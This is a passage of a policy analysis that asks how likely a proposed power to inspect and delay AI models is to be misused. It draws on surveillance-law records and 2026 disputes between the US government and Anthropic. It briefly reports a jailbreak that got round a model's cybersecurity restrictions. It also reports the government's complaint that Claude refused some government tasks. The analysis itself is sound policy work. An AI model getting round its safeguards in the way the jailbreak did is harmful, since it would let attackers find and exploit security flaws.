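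In *Szabó* the judges asked how officials could abuse the law, without waiting for anyone to do it, and Article 18 lets judges examine conduct later. This partly answers the objection most relevant to repurposing, that courts judge a power as written while the danger lies in what a later government does with it. But both protections depend on the government obeying the court. Hungary had to reform its surveillance law after *Szabó*. In March 2023, almost seven years after the judgment became final, the Council of Europe committee that supervises such reforms expressed its "deepest concern" about Hungary's response, according to Daily News Hungary's *Severe problems found in Hungary concerning secret surveillance*. The previous October, the authorities had told the committee that the legislative process was under preparation.

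## How often security powers are repurposed

The European Court of Human Rights can rule against a surveillance law because of how officials could abuse it. A legislature deciding whether to create the inspect-and-delay power also needs a base rate, the share of comparable past powers that officials abused. Nobody has produced one that both critics and supporters of security powers accept.

### Why no agreed rate exists

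Journalists and campaigners rarely write about police databases that weren't misused, so collections of their cases can show how repurposing happens, but not how often. For example, in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems from countries as different as the Netherlands and China. They chose systems with enough public documentation and looked for features that enable authoritarian practices, leaving features that might prevent them for later work. They found enabling features in both democracies and autocracies. Their list of warning signs is useful, but it can't show how often systems are repurposed, because they weren't looking for systems that had stayed harmless.

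Secrecy biases the sample in the opposite direction. In 2024 the Cato Institute sued for records of how often officials had broken the rules of one American surveillance programme. *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702* (Tuccille, 2026) reports that the FBI has since disclosed holding 39,650 pages that may be relevant. As of June it had released none of them, so any abuses that appear only in those pages are missing from every count.

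Calculating a rate also requires knowing how many powers legislatures have granted, and hardly anyone counts them. It isn't clear what counts as one power. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, for example, runs to 342 pages. A researcher who treats it as a single power will probably conclude that officials repurposed it, but may find a very low rate of repurposing after dividing it into a hundred powers, most of them obscure.

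People also disagree about what to count, including whether to count extensions that a legislature has approved. Suppose Congress lets a counter-terrorism programme pursue drug traffickers, a policeman uses it to look up his former wife, and a president uses it to follow an opponent. A critic may count three cases of repurposing, while someone worried only about tyranny may count just the last.

### Higgs's ratchet and its critics

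In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that the American government takes on new functions during a war or a depression and gives up only some of them afterward, so each crisis leaves it larger than it would otherwise have been. He thought that ideas mattered as well as budgets, because people who had lived under emergency controls came to see them as normal.

This is the ratchet thesis. A ratchet stays wherever it stops. Crooked Timber (2010), an academic blog, explains that moderate effort will move a ratchet in one direction, but nobody can move it back without breaking the mechanism.

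Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, object that the theory doesn't identify a mechanism that would keep legislators from repealing a law after the crisis in which they passed it. They also doubt the theory's assumptions about rationality, since people who could see that emergency measures would never lapse should be reluctant to accept them. They think long-term changes in technology and population explain the growth of executive power better than repeated emergencies do, and they point to the growth of individual rights as a possible trend in the other direction. Governments have reversed some of their harshest measures. For example, Congress repealed the Sedition Act of 1918, which had made it a crime to abuse the government in print, within about three years.

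Higgs's supporters can suggest mechanisms that would make repeal less likely, though not impossible. An agency's staff and contractors will fight to keep a power their salaries depend on, while the millions of people who would each benefit slightly from repeal hardly notice it. Bradley (2013) also mentions that an emergency may create precedents that distort the law in more normal times.

In a later exchange, Posner and Vermeule argued in *Emergencies and Political Change* (2004) that emergencies also bring progress. They credited the Civil War with the emancipation of the slaves, the Great Depression with social security, and the First World War with votes for women. These examples support the claim that lasting measures can be good, but because all three reforms lasted, they also count against the idea that emergency measures fade when the emergency does. Posner and Vermeule could reply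 that the reforms lasted because people wanted them. That is probably true, and it suggests that a power is most likely to survive if it is popular or if few people notice it, both of which might well apply to inspections of data centres.

Some evidence concerns how much power legislatures grant in the first place. *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7* (Vermeule, 2008) examined three statutes that followed terrorist attacks and found that each gave the executive substantially less than it had asked for. After 11 September, the White House wanted authority to use force against "any future acts of terrorism or aggression", but Congress limited the authority to those responsible for the attacks and anyone who harboured them. The administration also asked to detain foreigners indefinitely without judicial review, and Congress allowed seven days with review. In Britain, Tony Blair's government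 asked for the power to detain terrorism suspects for 90 days and lost the vote.

Three statutes are a small sample, and they show which powers executives received rather than how they used them. From 2014, the United States relied on the first of these laws to fight the Islamic State, which was not behind the attacks of 2001 and had since broken with al-Qaeda. Congress had narrowed the text, but presidents of both parties read it broadly. Most of the controversial parts of the PATRIOT Act, which Congress had set to expire in 2005, became permanent with slight changes.

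Even if security powers were never withdrawn, that wouldn't show how often they are repurposed, because a power can last without changing its purpose. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979. His successors renewed it every year for more than 45 years, and it is still about Iran. But the longer a power lasts, the more time later officials have to find new uses for it.

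The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt looked for evidence of misuse across countries in *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022). They report that about nine in ten constitutions have emergency provisions. They also found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency, even though such provisions are meant to save lives. They think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to expand their power.

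The result casts doubt on the assumption that stronger emergency powers save lives. But it measures misuse only indirectly, since the researchers observed deaths and inferred the motive. Countries that give their executives more power may also differ in ways that make disasters deadlier, such as having weaker local government. The study also doesn't show what fraction of emergency powers governments abused.

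### Secret searches and the meaning of "purpose"

Some of the best official figures on repurposing concern delayed-notice search warrants, or "sneak and peek" warrants. These let officers search a place secretly and tell the owner later, normally within 30 days. Section 213 of the PATRIOT Act wrote them into federal law. According to the digital-rights group EFF, the Department of Justice told Congress it needed the warrants to investigate terrorists without tipping them off.

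Very few delayed-notice search warrants concern terrorism. In EFF's tally of the official reports, terrorism cases accounted for 37 of 3,970 requests in 2010 and 51 of 11,129 in 2013. Courts issued close to 20,000 warrants in the 2020 fiscal year, fewer than 250 of them for terrorism investigations and more than 70 per cent for drug cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20* (2021). Judges rarely refuse requests. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023* lists 73 denials out of 16,987 requests that year.

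EFF concludes that police turned an exceptional power into an everyday tool. On that reading, about 99 per cent of the warrants are repurposed. But the statute allows them for any federal crime, and the Justice Department said so at the time. *Implementation of the USA PATRIOT Act*, the record of a 2005 U.S. House hearing, includes a 2004 department report that calls them "A Vital and Time-Honored Tool for Fighting Crime". Two leading appeals-court cases on secret searches before 2001 both concerned methamphetamine. It would be at least as accurate as EFF's conclusion to say that Congress used a terrorist attack to settle the legality of a drug-enforcement technique. The rate of repurposing is close to zero if the power's purpose is what the statute permits, and close to 100 per cent if it is what officials emphasised when they asked for the power.

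The growth in secret searches is also less clear than it looks. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why the EFF -- and then others -- probably misunderstood the numbers* argues that the official count mixes secret entries into buildings with warrants for emails, phone locations and GPS trackers. Investigators used to obtain much of this information without a warrant, so part of the increase may reflect stronger privacy protection. The post quotes a draft article by the law professor Jonathan Witmer-Rich, who concluded that nobody could separate the different kinds of search in the published data. This objection casts much more doubt on how fast secret searches have grown than on the finding that only a tiny share of them concern terrorism.

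For the inspect-and-delay power, the lesson is to compare later uses with the statute as well as with the speeches.

### Searching foreign intelligence for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. When those foreigners write to Americans, the agencies collect those messages too, and the FBI can then search the collected communications for a particular American. Critics call these searches a way around the warrant requirement.

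These searches fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, according to official figures reported by Newsday (2025). The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) summarises a later staff report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, which put the number for 2025 at 7,400 and the FBI's compliance with its search rules at 98.5 per cent. The staff inferred that recent reforms were deterring unnecessary searches, but worried that agents had also become reluctant to make proper ones.

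If these figures are right, rules can reduce misuse of a power without abolishing the power. But 7,400 searches is about a third more than the year before, and the count may be incomplete. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* reports that agencies used filtering tools to pick out Americans' messages without logging a search, so those searches were missing from both the audits and the annual totals. The Justice Department now treats use of the FBI's filter as a search and records it, but part of the earlier fall in the count could still have come from agents using the filter instead of the search box.

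A total can also fall while the most worrying uses increase. Tuccille reports a claim that "sensitive" searches, which cover American journalists and political and religious organisations, rose sharply in 2025. A sensitive search isn't necessarily an improper one, since a foreign spy may target a journalist. The evidence of political misuse is firmer for earlier years. In a ruling released in 2023, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described improper searches for people arrested during the unrest of 2020 and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

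The programme has also widened lawfully. In 2025 the surveillance court approved a new certification for counter-narcotics, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the federal government. A judge's approval makes this very different from a secret search for campaign donors, but anyone who opposed the programme because it might spread from spies and terrorists to drugs was right about that risk.

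Section 702 also complicates the ratchet thesis. Bipartisan opposition defeated attempts to extend it in June 2026, according to the Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026), so legislators can evidently refuse to renew a major security power. But in October, Homeland Security News Wire reported that the programme would shut down the following March unless Congress acted, so the refusal hadn't ended the surveillance.

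### Stops, contact tracing and cameras

Section 44 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 let police stop and search anyone in an authorised area without reasonable suspicion. Home Office statistics for the year to March 2010 record 101,248 such searches in Great Britain, which led to 506 arrests, none for a terrorism offence. Random searches might still deter an attacker, so the lack of terrorism arrests doesn't prove that officers had other aims. However, Lord Carlile, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism law, found that some officers had searched people who plainly weren't suspects to make the figures look more racially balanced.

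In 2003 London police had also used section 44 on Kevin Gillan, who was on his way to protest at an arms fair, and Pennie Quinton, a journalist covering the protest. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2010 that the power was too broad and lacked adequate safeguards. The British government suspended it that summer and later replaced it.

In Singapore, police gained access to data collected for contact tracing. The government launched its TraceTogether app in March 2020 and promised to use the data only to trace contacts of people with Covid-19. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that police could obtain the data under the ordinary criminal procedure code. Police had already sought it in a murder investigation. After a public outcry, parliament limited police access to seven categories of serious crime.

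This case is minor if we count uses, with a single murder inquiry among millions of users, but it is a clear failure if we count broken promises. The case also shows that a power can be repurposed without being changed, because an older law can give someone else access. Records from AI inspections would be exposed in the same way unless the inspection statute stopped other agencies from demanding them.

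Nobody can tell from the search logs whether misuse of Flock Safety's licence-plate readers is rare or common. The American company has cameras in more than 6,000 cities. Sania and colleagues report that informal sharing has let federal agencies get around state limits on the data. Police have to log a reason for each search, but investigators found that many entries were too vague to audit, and the company can't detect abuse by its users.

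The same paper describes a more extreme case in Moscow, where the metro introduced a system that lets passengers pay by facial recognition. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Russia is a poor guide to a country with independent courts, but the Moscow system did not start as a security power.

### Powers that stayed within their purpose

Section 47A, which replaced section 44, allows searches without individual suspicion only if a senior officer reasonably suspects that an act of terrorism will take place and considers the searches necessary to prevent it. Officers had used section 44 about 100,000 times in one year. Police in Great Britain left the new power unused for years, although the terrorist threat remained, and first used it in September 2017, after the bombing of a train at Parsons Green in London. The narrower wording is the most obvious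 explanation for the drop, although political embarrassment over section 44 probably contributed.

American regulators' powers to stop dangerous products are closer to a delay order. Since 2011 the Food and Drug Administration has been able to order a food company to recall contaminated products. It issued its first such order in April 2018, after a company refused to recall kratom, a herbal product, that contained salmonella. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground all aircraft of one type, as it did with the DC-10 in 1979, the Boeing 787 in 2013 and the 737 MAX in 2019. People argued about whether the agency acted quickly enough, but each grounding followed a crash or a battery failure.

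These powers may have stayed within their purpose because other people can check the reason for using them. A laboratory can test for salmonella, and everyone can see a crashed plane. An agency that delays an AI model because it expects a catastrophe would have less to show the public, particularly if the evidence is a secret description of how to build a weapon.

### Three reference classes for the inspect-and-delay power

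Estimating a base rate requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to count. In this example, the feared event is at least one recorded use of a power against people because of their politics, protest or journalism. Drug searches and lawful extensions don't count.

One possible class is powers to search or monitor people. Of the five described above with official records (delayed-notice warrants, Section 702, section 44, section 47A and TraceTogether), two were misused politically, if the searches at the arms fair count. Another is powers to stop a dangerous product, and neither of the two examples has any known political misuse. In a third, each use of a power is a separate case. If the FBI's 98.5 per cent compliance rate applied to all 7,400 searches about Americans in 2025, about 110 broke the rules, counting all breaches, political or not.

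Two cases without misuse don't show that the risk is zero. Laplace's rule of succession corrects for small samples by adding two imaginary cases, one with misuse and one without. With *k* cases of misuse among *n* powers, the estimate is (*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Each range in the table has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true rate, if every rate seemed equally likely beforehand and the cases are a fair sample.

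| Reference class | Cases | Raw rate | Corrected estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers to search or monitor people | 2 of 5 | 40% | 43% | 12–78% |
| Powers to stop a dangerous product | 0 of 2 | 0% | 25% | 1–71% |
| FBI searches about Americans in 2025 (any breach of the rules) | About 110 of 7,400 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2–1.8% |

Inspections are more like the powers in the search class, and delays are more like those in the product class. The ranges for the two classes overlap so much that the data can't show which kind of power is safer. The estimates also depend heavily on single cases. If the arms-fair searches don't qualify, the estimate for search powers falls from 43 to 29 per cent. A critic might add broadcast licensing to the product class, because AI models produce speech as television stations do. Richard Nixon talked in 1972 of making trouble for the *Washington Post*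 when its stations' licences came up for renewal, and counting that as misuse raises the estimate for product powers from 25 to 40 per cent.

The FBI figure looks far more reassuring, but it is a rate per use, and a low rate per use is compatible with a high chance that somebody eventually misuses the power. Suppose the agency issues 40 delay orders over a decade, each with an independent 1.5 per cent chance of being improper. The chance of at least one improper order is 1 − 0.985⁴⁰, or about 45 per cent. Independence is also a generous assumption, since an official who wants to punish critics won't stop at one order.

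None of the ranges allows for selection bias. If the five search powers are the best-known of a group of 20, and the other 15 were never misused, the corrected estimate drops to 14 per cent, with a range of 3 to 30. If instead secrecy hid political misuse of one more of the original five, the corrected estimate for those five rises to 57 per cent. A legislator could defend quite different starting points, but these cases don't support treating political misuse as either negligible or almost certain. The 2026 actions against AI companies are better evidence about the likely holder of the AI safety power than about security powers in general, so a legislator should use them to adjust the estimate rather than count them as further cases.

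Better records would narrow the range. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, the yearly figures on delayed-notice warrants exist only because Congress required them in a 2005 bill. Those figures still can't show how often police secretly enter homes. A statute creating the inspect-and-delay power could require separate counts of inspections, delay orders and other agencies' requests for the files, with the legal ground for each. It could also require an independent auditor to check a random sample.

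## What the record of the likely holder shows

A base rate is most useful when nobody knows much about the body that would hold the power. A car insurer sets a new driver's premium by age and address, then relies more on the driver's accident record as it grows. Similarly, a legislator should give more weight to a government's record if the same officials would hold the new power, if they have already had the means and a motive to misuse a similar one, and if someone independent has checked what they did. Several separate incidents are also stronger evidence than several accounts of the same one.

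A record partly reflects the particular officials in office, who eventually leave. President Trump's term ends in January 2029, while the inspect-and-delay power could last for decades. Suppose the chance of political misuse is 10 per cent a year under the present officials and 2 per cent a year under their successors. If the power takes effect in January 2027, the chance of at least one misuse within ten years is 31 per cent (1 − 0.9² × 0.98⁸). Applying the present officials' rate to all ten years gives 65 per cent, and applying the successors' rate gives 18 per cent. These rates are invented, and the successors' rate could turn out to be the higher one, since nobody knows who they will be. Some of what the present officials do will also outlast them, because a later president inherits any legal interpretation that a court has approved, along with staff who know how to use it.

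### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to let it use the Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

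Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the firm a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he issued formal designations under two procurement laws. The government had never before publicly applied such a designation to an American company, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

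Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts, and it won one case and lost the other.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
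| Court and date | Federal district court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, 25 September |
| Finding on motive | Retaliation for criticising the government | A dispute over a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin applied the usual test for retaliation under the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions, and the government then had to show that it would have done the same anyway. Lin found that the government couldn't show this. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, who had also been negotiating the contract. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth had announced the decision, and his reasons included the company's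 "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Michael had also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it has no access to the models once they are installed on the Pentagon's systems, and the government dropped that claim. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it.

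Under Section 3252's own necessity requirement, the secretary must determine in writing that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, and must tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth's determination included the required sentence, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that anyone had considered an alternative. His six identical notices to congressional committees didn't discuss any. The Pentagon's regulations also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead. This record matters for drafting an AI safety power because the safeguards did little to slow the officials down. The officials did most of the required paperwork, but only after their superior had announced the outcome.

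Lin left the Pentagon free to choose a supplier other than Anthropic, and she rejected the company's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

The D.C. Circuit read section 4713 much more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motive doesn't matter. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his concern that a "critical defense system" built on Claude might "fail to engage" as expected. He cited tasks Claude had refused to perform for government users and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation.

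According to the National Law Review's summary, the majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system. It held that a chance to contest the decision afterwards was enough, given the need to act quickly. It found no link between the designation and Anthropic's advocacy, because the Pentagon had never retaliated during years of such advocacy and had kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits on AI.

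Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, like the words around it in the statute. Otherwise, any contractor that openly enforces a restriction the secretary dislikes can become a national-security threat. A National Law Review article adds that a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying might also qualify as one.

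Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The company argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In the meantime, the section 4713 designation binds contractors.

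### Retaliation or a contract dispute

The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, since Katsas accepted that Lin could reasonably find no hostile intent under the narrower law, but they conflict on why the government acted. Both judges relied on the Pentagon's continued negotiations with Anthropic. Katsas thought they showed that officials didn't mind Anthropic's opinions, while Lin thought they showed that officials didn't believe their own warnings.

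The security case for dropping Claude is reasonable. A commander needs to know before a battle whether the software will work, and voters can't remove the head of an AI company as they can a president. Anthropic's evidence that it can't switch off an installed model doesn't fully answer the commander's concern, because the restrictions could be part of the training. However, people with military experience don't all share the Pentagon's view. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

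A worry about unreliable weapons explains why the Pentagon would stop using Claude, but not why the housing finance regulator had to stop, or why a company that sells boots to the army couldn't use Claude to do its accounts. The government conceded in court that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, but he still hadn't withdrawn it by the time of Lin's ruling in late August. This is the firmest evidence of misuse in the affair, because it shows that Hegseth claimed a power he didn't have, whatever his motives were.

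The courts' record is mixed. Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It contrasted the financial risk to one company with the danger of judges managing military technology during a war. A critic looking for cases in which a judge stopped an abuse before it did much harm would therefore find one success and, on Henderson's reading of the law, one failure.

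### Eighteen days of export controls

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei about Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos that the company had blocked from cybersecurity tasks. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, based on a copy that Bloomberg saw, reports that Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access, anywhere in the world. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

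Lutnick cited his legal authority but gave no reason for the restrictions. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* identifies the legal grounds as a 2018 law on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation meant to keep American products from foreign military intelligence. The department had not previously treated a model itself as a controlled item, or treated letting someone use it as an export.

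The reasons came out indirectly. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher had found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable 5's restrictions, and that Amazon's chief executive told officials about it. The fear was that hackers could then use the model to find unknown security flaws and write programs to exploit them. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow and said other models on the market could do the same things.

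Other accounts differ. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that at least one security researcher who saw the work called it defensive research, not a jailbreak. He also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with the company.

The department lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June, after meetings with Anthropic's technical staff, Lutnick decided that there were enough safeguards to let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a licence. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. The controls on Fable 5 remained until 30 June, when the department lifted the order.

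Someone who thinks this was abuse will say that the government labelled Anthropic an adversary in March, lost the first round in court, and then found another law to take its products off the market. Officials published neither the evidence nor a standard that other companies could follow. Anthropic had also recently filed for a stock-market listing, so an order lasting "until further notice" put it under great pressure to agree to whatever officials wanted.

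The order is easier to defend than the designation. A model that can write working attacks is a security concern, and a few days' delay might have mattered. Officials met the company on the next working day and ended the controls after 18 days. On 26 June another developer announced that it was limiting its new models to trusted partners at the government's request, which suggests the administration was worried about this kind of model and not only about Anthropic. There is no public evidence that anyone demanded a political concession in return for lifting the order.

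Without the officials' reasons, both readings are hard to test. If the jailbreak was as serious as officials believed, they could have said so publicly without describing how it worked. The order hurt millions of users for very little if the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic claimed. Although the order was worded to restrict access for foreigners, Americans lost access too.

This is the closest any American government has come to using something like the inspect-and-delay power. The 18 days are well within that power's 90-day limit. But an agency using the power would have had to find a catastrophic risk before acting, and Lutnick made no such finding in his letter.

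### Michael's warning

In an October interview with the news site The Information, Michael said that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and that the executive had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. By his account of the June order, reported in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. Michael added that people could count on the president to act urgently "should there ever be a real issue".

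The interview can be read as an ordinary warning from someone who enforces rules. Financial regulators often remind banks of their powers, and if companies believe a threat, the government may not have to carry it out. Michael also pointed to earlier limits on exporting encryption, so he could say that the practice isn't new.

As the Cato Institute objected, no statute defines when officials may punish a company for failing to "cooperate". In June, by the official's account, cooperating would have meant withdrawing a model with a security flaw. In February it would have meant removing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A company that hears both demands from the same official can't tell which of its future decisions he will regard as a security problem. Two hours is also very little time to consider a milder measure.

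Michael now has a larger role. On the White House's superintelligence task force, he is responsible for the government's relationship with AI developers and for how they report incidents. If Congress created an inspection agency in 2027, he might well be a candidate to direct it.

### From the record to the new power

The same departments appear in the bills before Congress. The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would give emergency powers to the secretary of commerce, who signed the June order. The American AI Security Act would assign reviews to the National Security Agency, which is part of Hegseth's department. The AI Kill Switch Act relies on the Department of Homeland Security, whose leaders ordered staff to block Claude after Trump's post.

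However, Congress wrote none of the laws in these cases for AI safety. Two protect government systems from tampering by suppliers, and the third keeps technology from foreign adversaries. The events are therefore better evidence about the officials than about how a statute with a defined danger, a time limit and a right of appeal would work. No law let officials suspend a dangerous model, which is a plausible excuse for stretching an old law in the June order. That excuse doesn't work for February, when officials chose to go beyond a suitable power they already had. Ordinary procurement rules let the Pentagon stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

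How far this should move a legislator depends on how much likelier such a record is from officials who would misuse a delay power than from officials who wouldn't. Take the 25 per cent estimate for powers to stop a dangerous product, which means odds of 1 to 3:

| View of the 2026 record | How much likelier from officials who would misuse the power | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly a contract dispute and a real security scare | 1.2 times | 29% |
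| Retaliation in February, a defensible order in June | 3 times | 50% |
| Three independent proofs of abuse, each with a ratio of 3 | 27 times | 90% |

The ratios are only illustrations, but multiplying them, as the last row does, is a mistake because it counts one bad relationship three times. The three events involve the same company and many of the same officials, and Michael's interview partly describes the June order. The middle row seems closest to the evidence, given the thin public record about June and the ban that the government admitted it had no authority to impose. Even that row doesn't show how the government would treat a developer with which it had no quarrel.

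Even someone who prefers the first row has to consider what the next administration will inherit. If the D.C. Circuit's reading survives, a president of either party can exclude a supplier for building lawful restrictions into its product, without having to show any hostile intent. Hoefer similarly argues that each enforcement decision under the June order becomes a precedent, until the precedents work like a rule that nobody debated.

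### Brussels and London

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate and restrict models, demand documents, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike Lutnick, it works under a statute written for AI, and the EU's Court of Justice can review its decisions and cancel its fines. Four months is too short to show how it will behave under pressure.

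The Commission's older record with online platforms gives some indication of how it might use such a power. In August 2024, hours before Elon Musk interviewed Trump on X, the commissioner Thierry Breton published a letter reminding Musk of his duties under EU law on harmful content. Critics saw the letter as a threat over a political conversation, while Breton's supporters saw it as a reminder of rules that applied to every large platform. The next day the Commission said that Breton had not agreed the letter's timing or wording with its president or his fellow commissioners, and he left office the following month. The Commission's members come from 27 countries and many parties, which makes it harder for one of them to pursue a personal grudge. That protects a company less if most of the commissioners share the grudge, as some American critics suspect they do against US companies.

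Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. It can't demand access, delay a release or fine anyone, and the government's September 2026 update on AI listed no bill that would change this. The institute has published embarrassing results about leading models, including the simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra, and developers still work with it. This record is good evidence of its technical skill but weak evidence of restraint, because without the power to stop a model, it has little to threaten a company with.

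The institute also shows how easily a government can change the direction of a body that was not set up by statute. In February 2025 ministers renamed it, replacing "Safety" with "Security", and said that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Someone who fears that "safety" will expand to cover political speech should welcome that choice, but a later minister could reverse it as quickly. The institute's years of voluntary testing suggest that it could recognise a dangerous model, but they don't show how it would respond if Parliament gave it the inspect-and-delay power and a minister wanted a critic's model delayed.

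## Whether the power works

A power to inspect and delay AI models isn't worth even a small risk of abuse if it prevents no disasters. Supporters therefore need an operational case, meaning evidence that the power achieves its stated purpose and that other means would do worse. Security agencies often say they have such evidence but can't publish it. For a few surveillance powers, governments have let independent reviewers read the secret files and report on what the power had achieved.

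### Two telephone programmes that found little

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five members with high security clearances. In *Statement of David Medine* (2014), its chairman told Congress that the Board's task was to make sure counter-terrorism efforts are balanced with privacy and civil liberties. The Board could therefore ask both whether a programme worked and whether its results were worth the intrusion.

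The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's first big review, *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), examined a programme that Edward Snowden had exposed the year before. The National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting nearly all the call records of certain American telephone companies. The records contained the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said. Analysts could start from a number they reasonably suspected was linked to terrorism and trace its contacts, then the contacts of those contacts.

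The Board received classified briefings and documents and examined a handful of investigations in detail, according to Free Government Information. It asked what the records had added to what investigators learned by other means. The ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective* reports that the majority found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. Two of the five members disagreed with the conclusions of the Board's report.

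David Anderson, a barrister who reviewed similar British powers, quotes the Board's summary in *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016). In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect. He wasn't planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. The programme's leads about known suspects largely duplicated the FBI's own work, but it also helped to show that some foreign plots had no American connection.

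A defender could reply that a more complete database might have done better. Officials told the press in 2014 that the NSA was collecting less than 30 per cent of American call data, because people were switching to mobile phones. But this reply treats a power's failure as a reason to expand it, and an AI agency that missed a dangerous model could use the same reasoning to argue for a lower computing threshold.

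Congress replaced the programme in 2015. Under the new system, the telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA could obtain them only in limited ways and under a court order (Landau and Lubin, 2020, *Examining the Anomalies, Explaining the Value*). The FBI's director, James Comey, predicted that the new system "should work as well or better than what we used to have".

The NSA suspended its call records programme in early 2019. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the NSA had issued 15 intelligence reports using the records, and that only two gave the FBI new information (Setzer, 2020, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*). After one, agents vetted someone and took no further action. The other led to a foreign intelligence investigation. A separate statement in the Board's report puts the programme's cost at over $100 million, or more than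 $50 million for each report that gave the FBI new information. That figure doesn't measure what the information was worth, a question John Mueller and Mark Stewart addressed when they costed the original programme.

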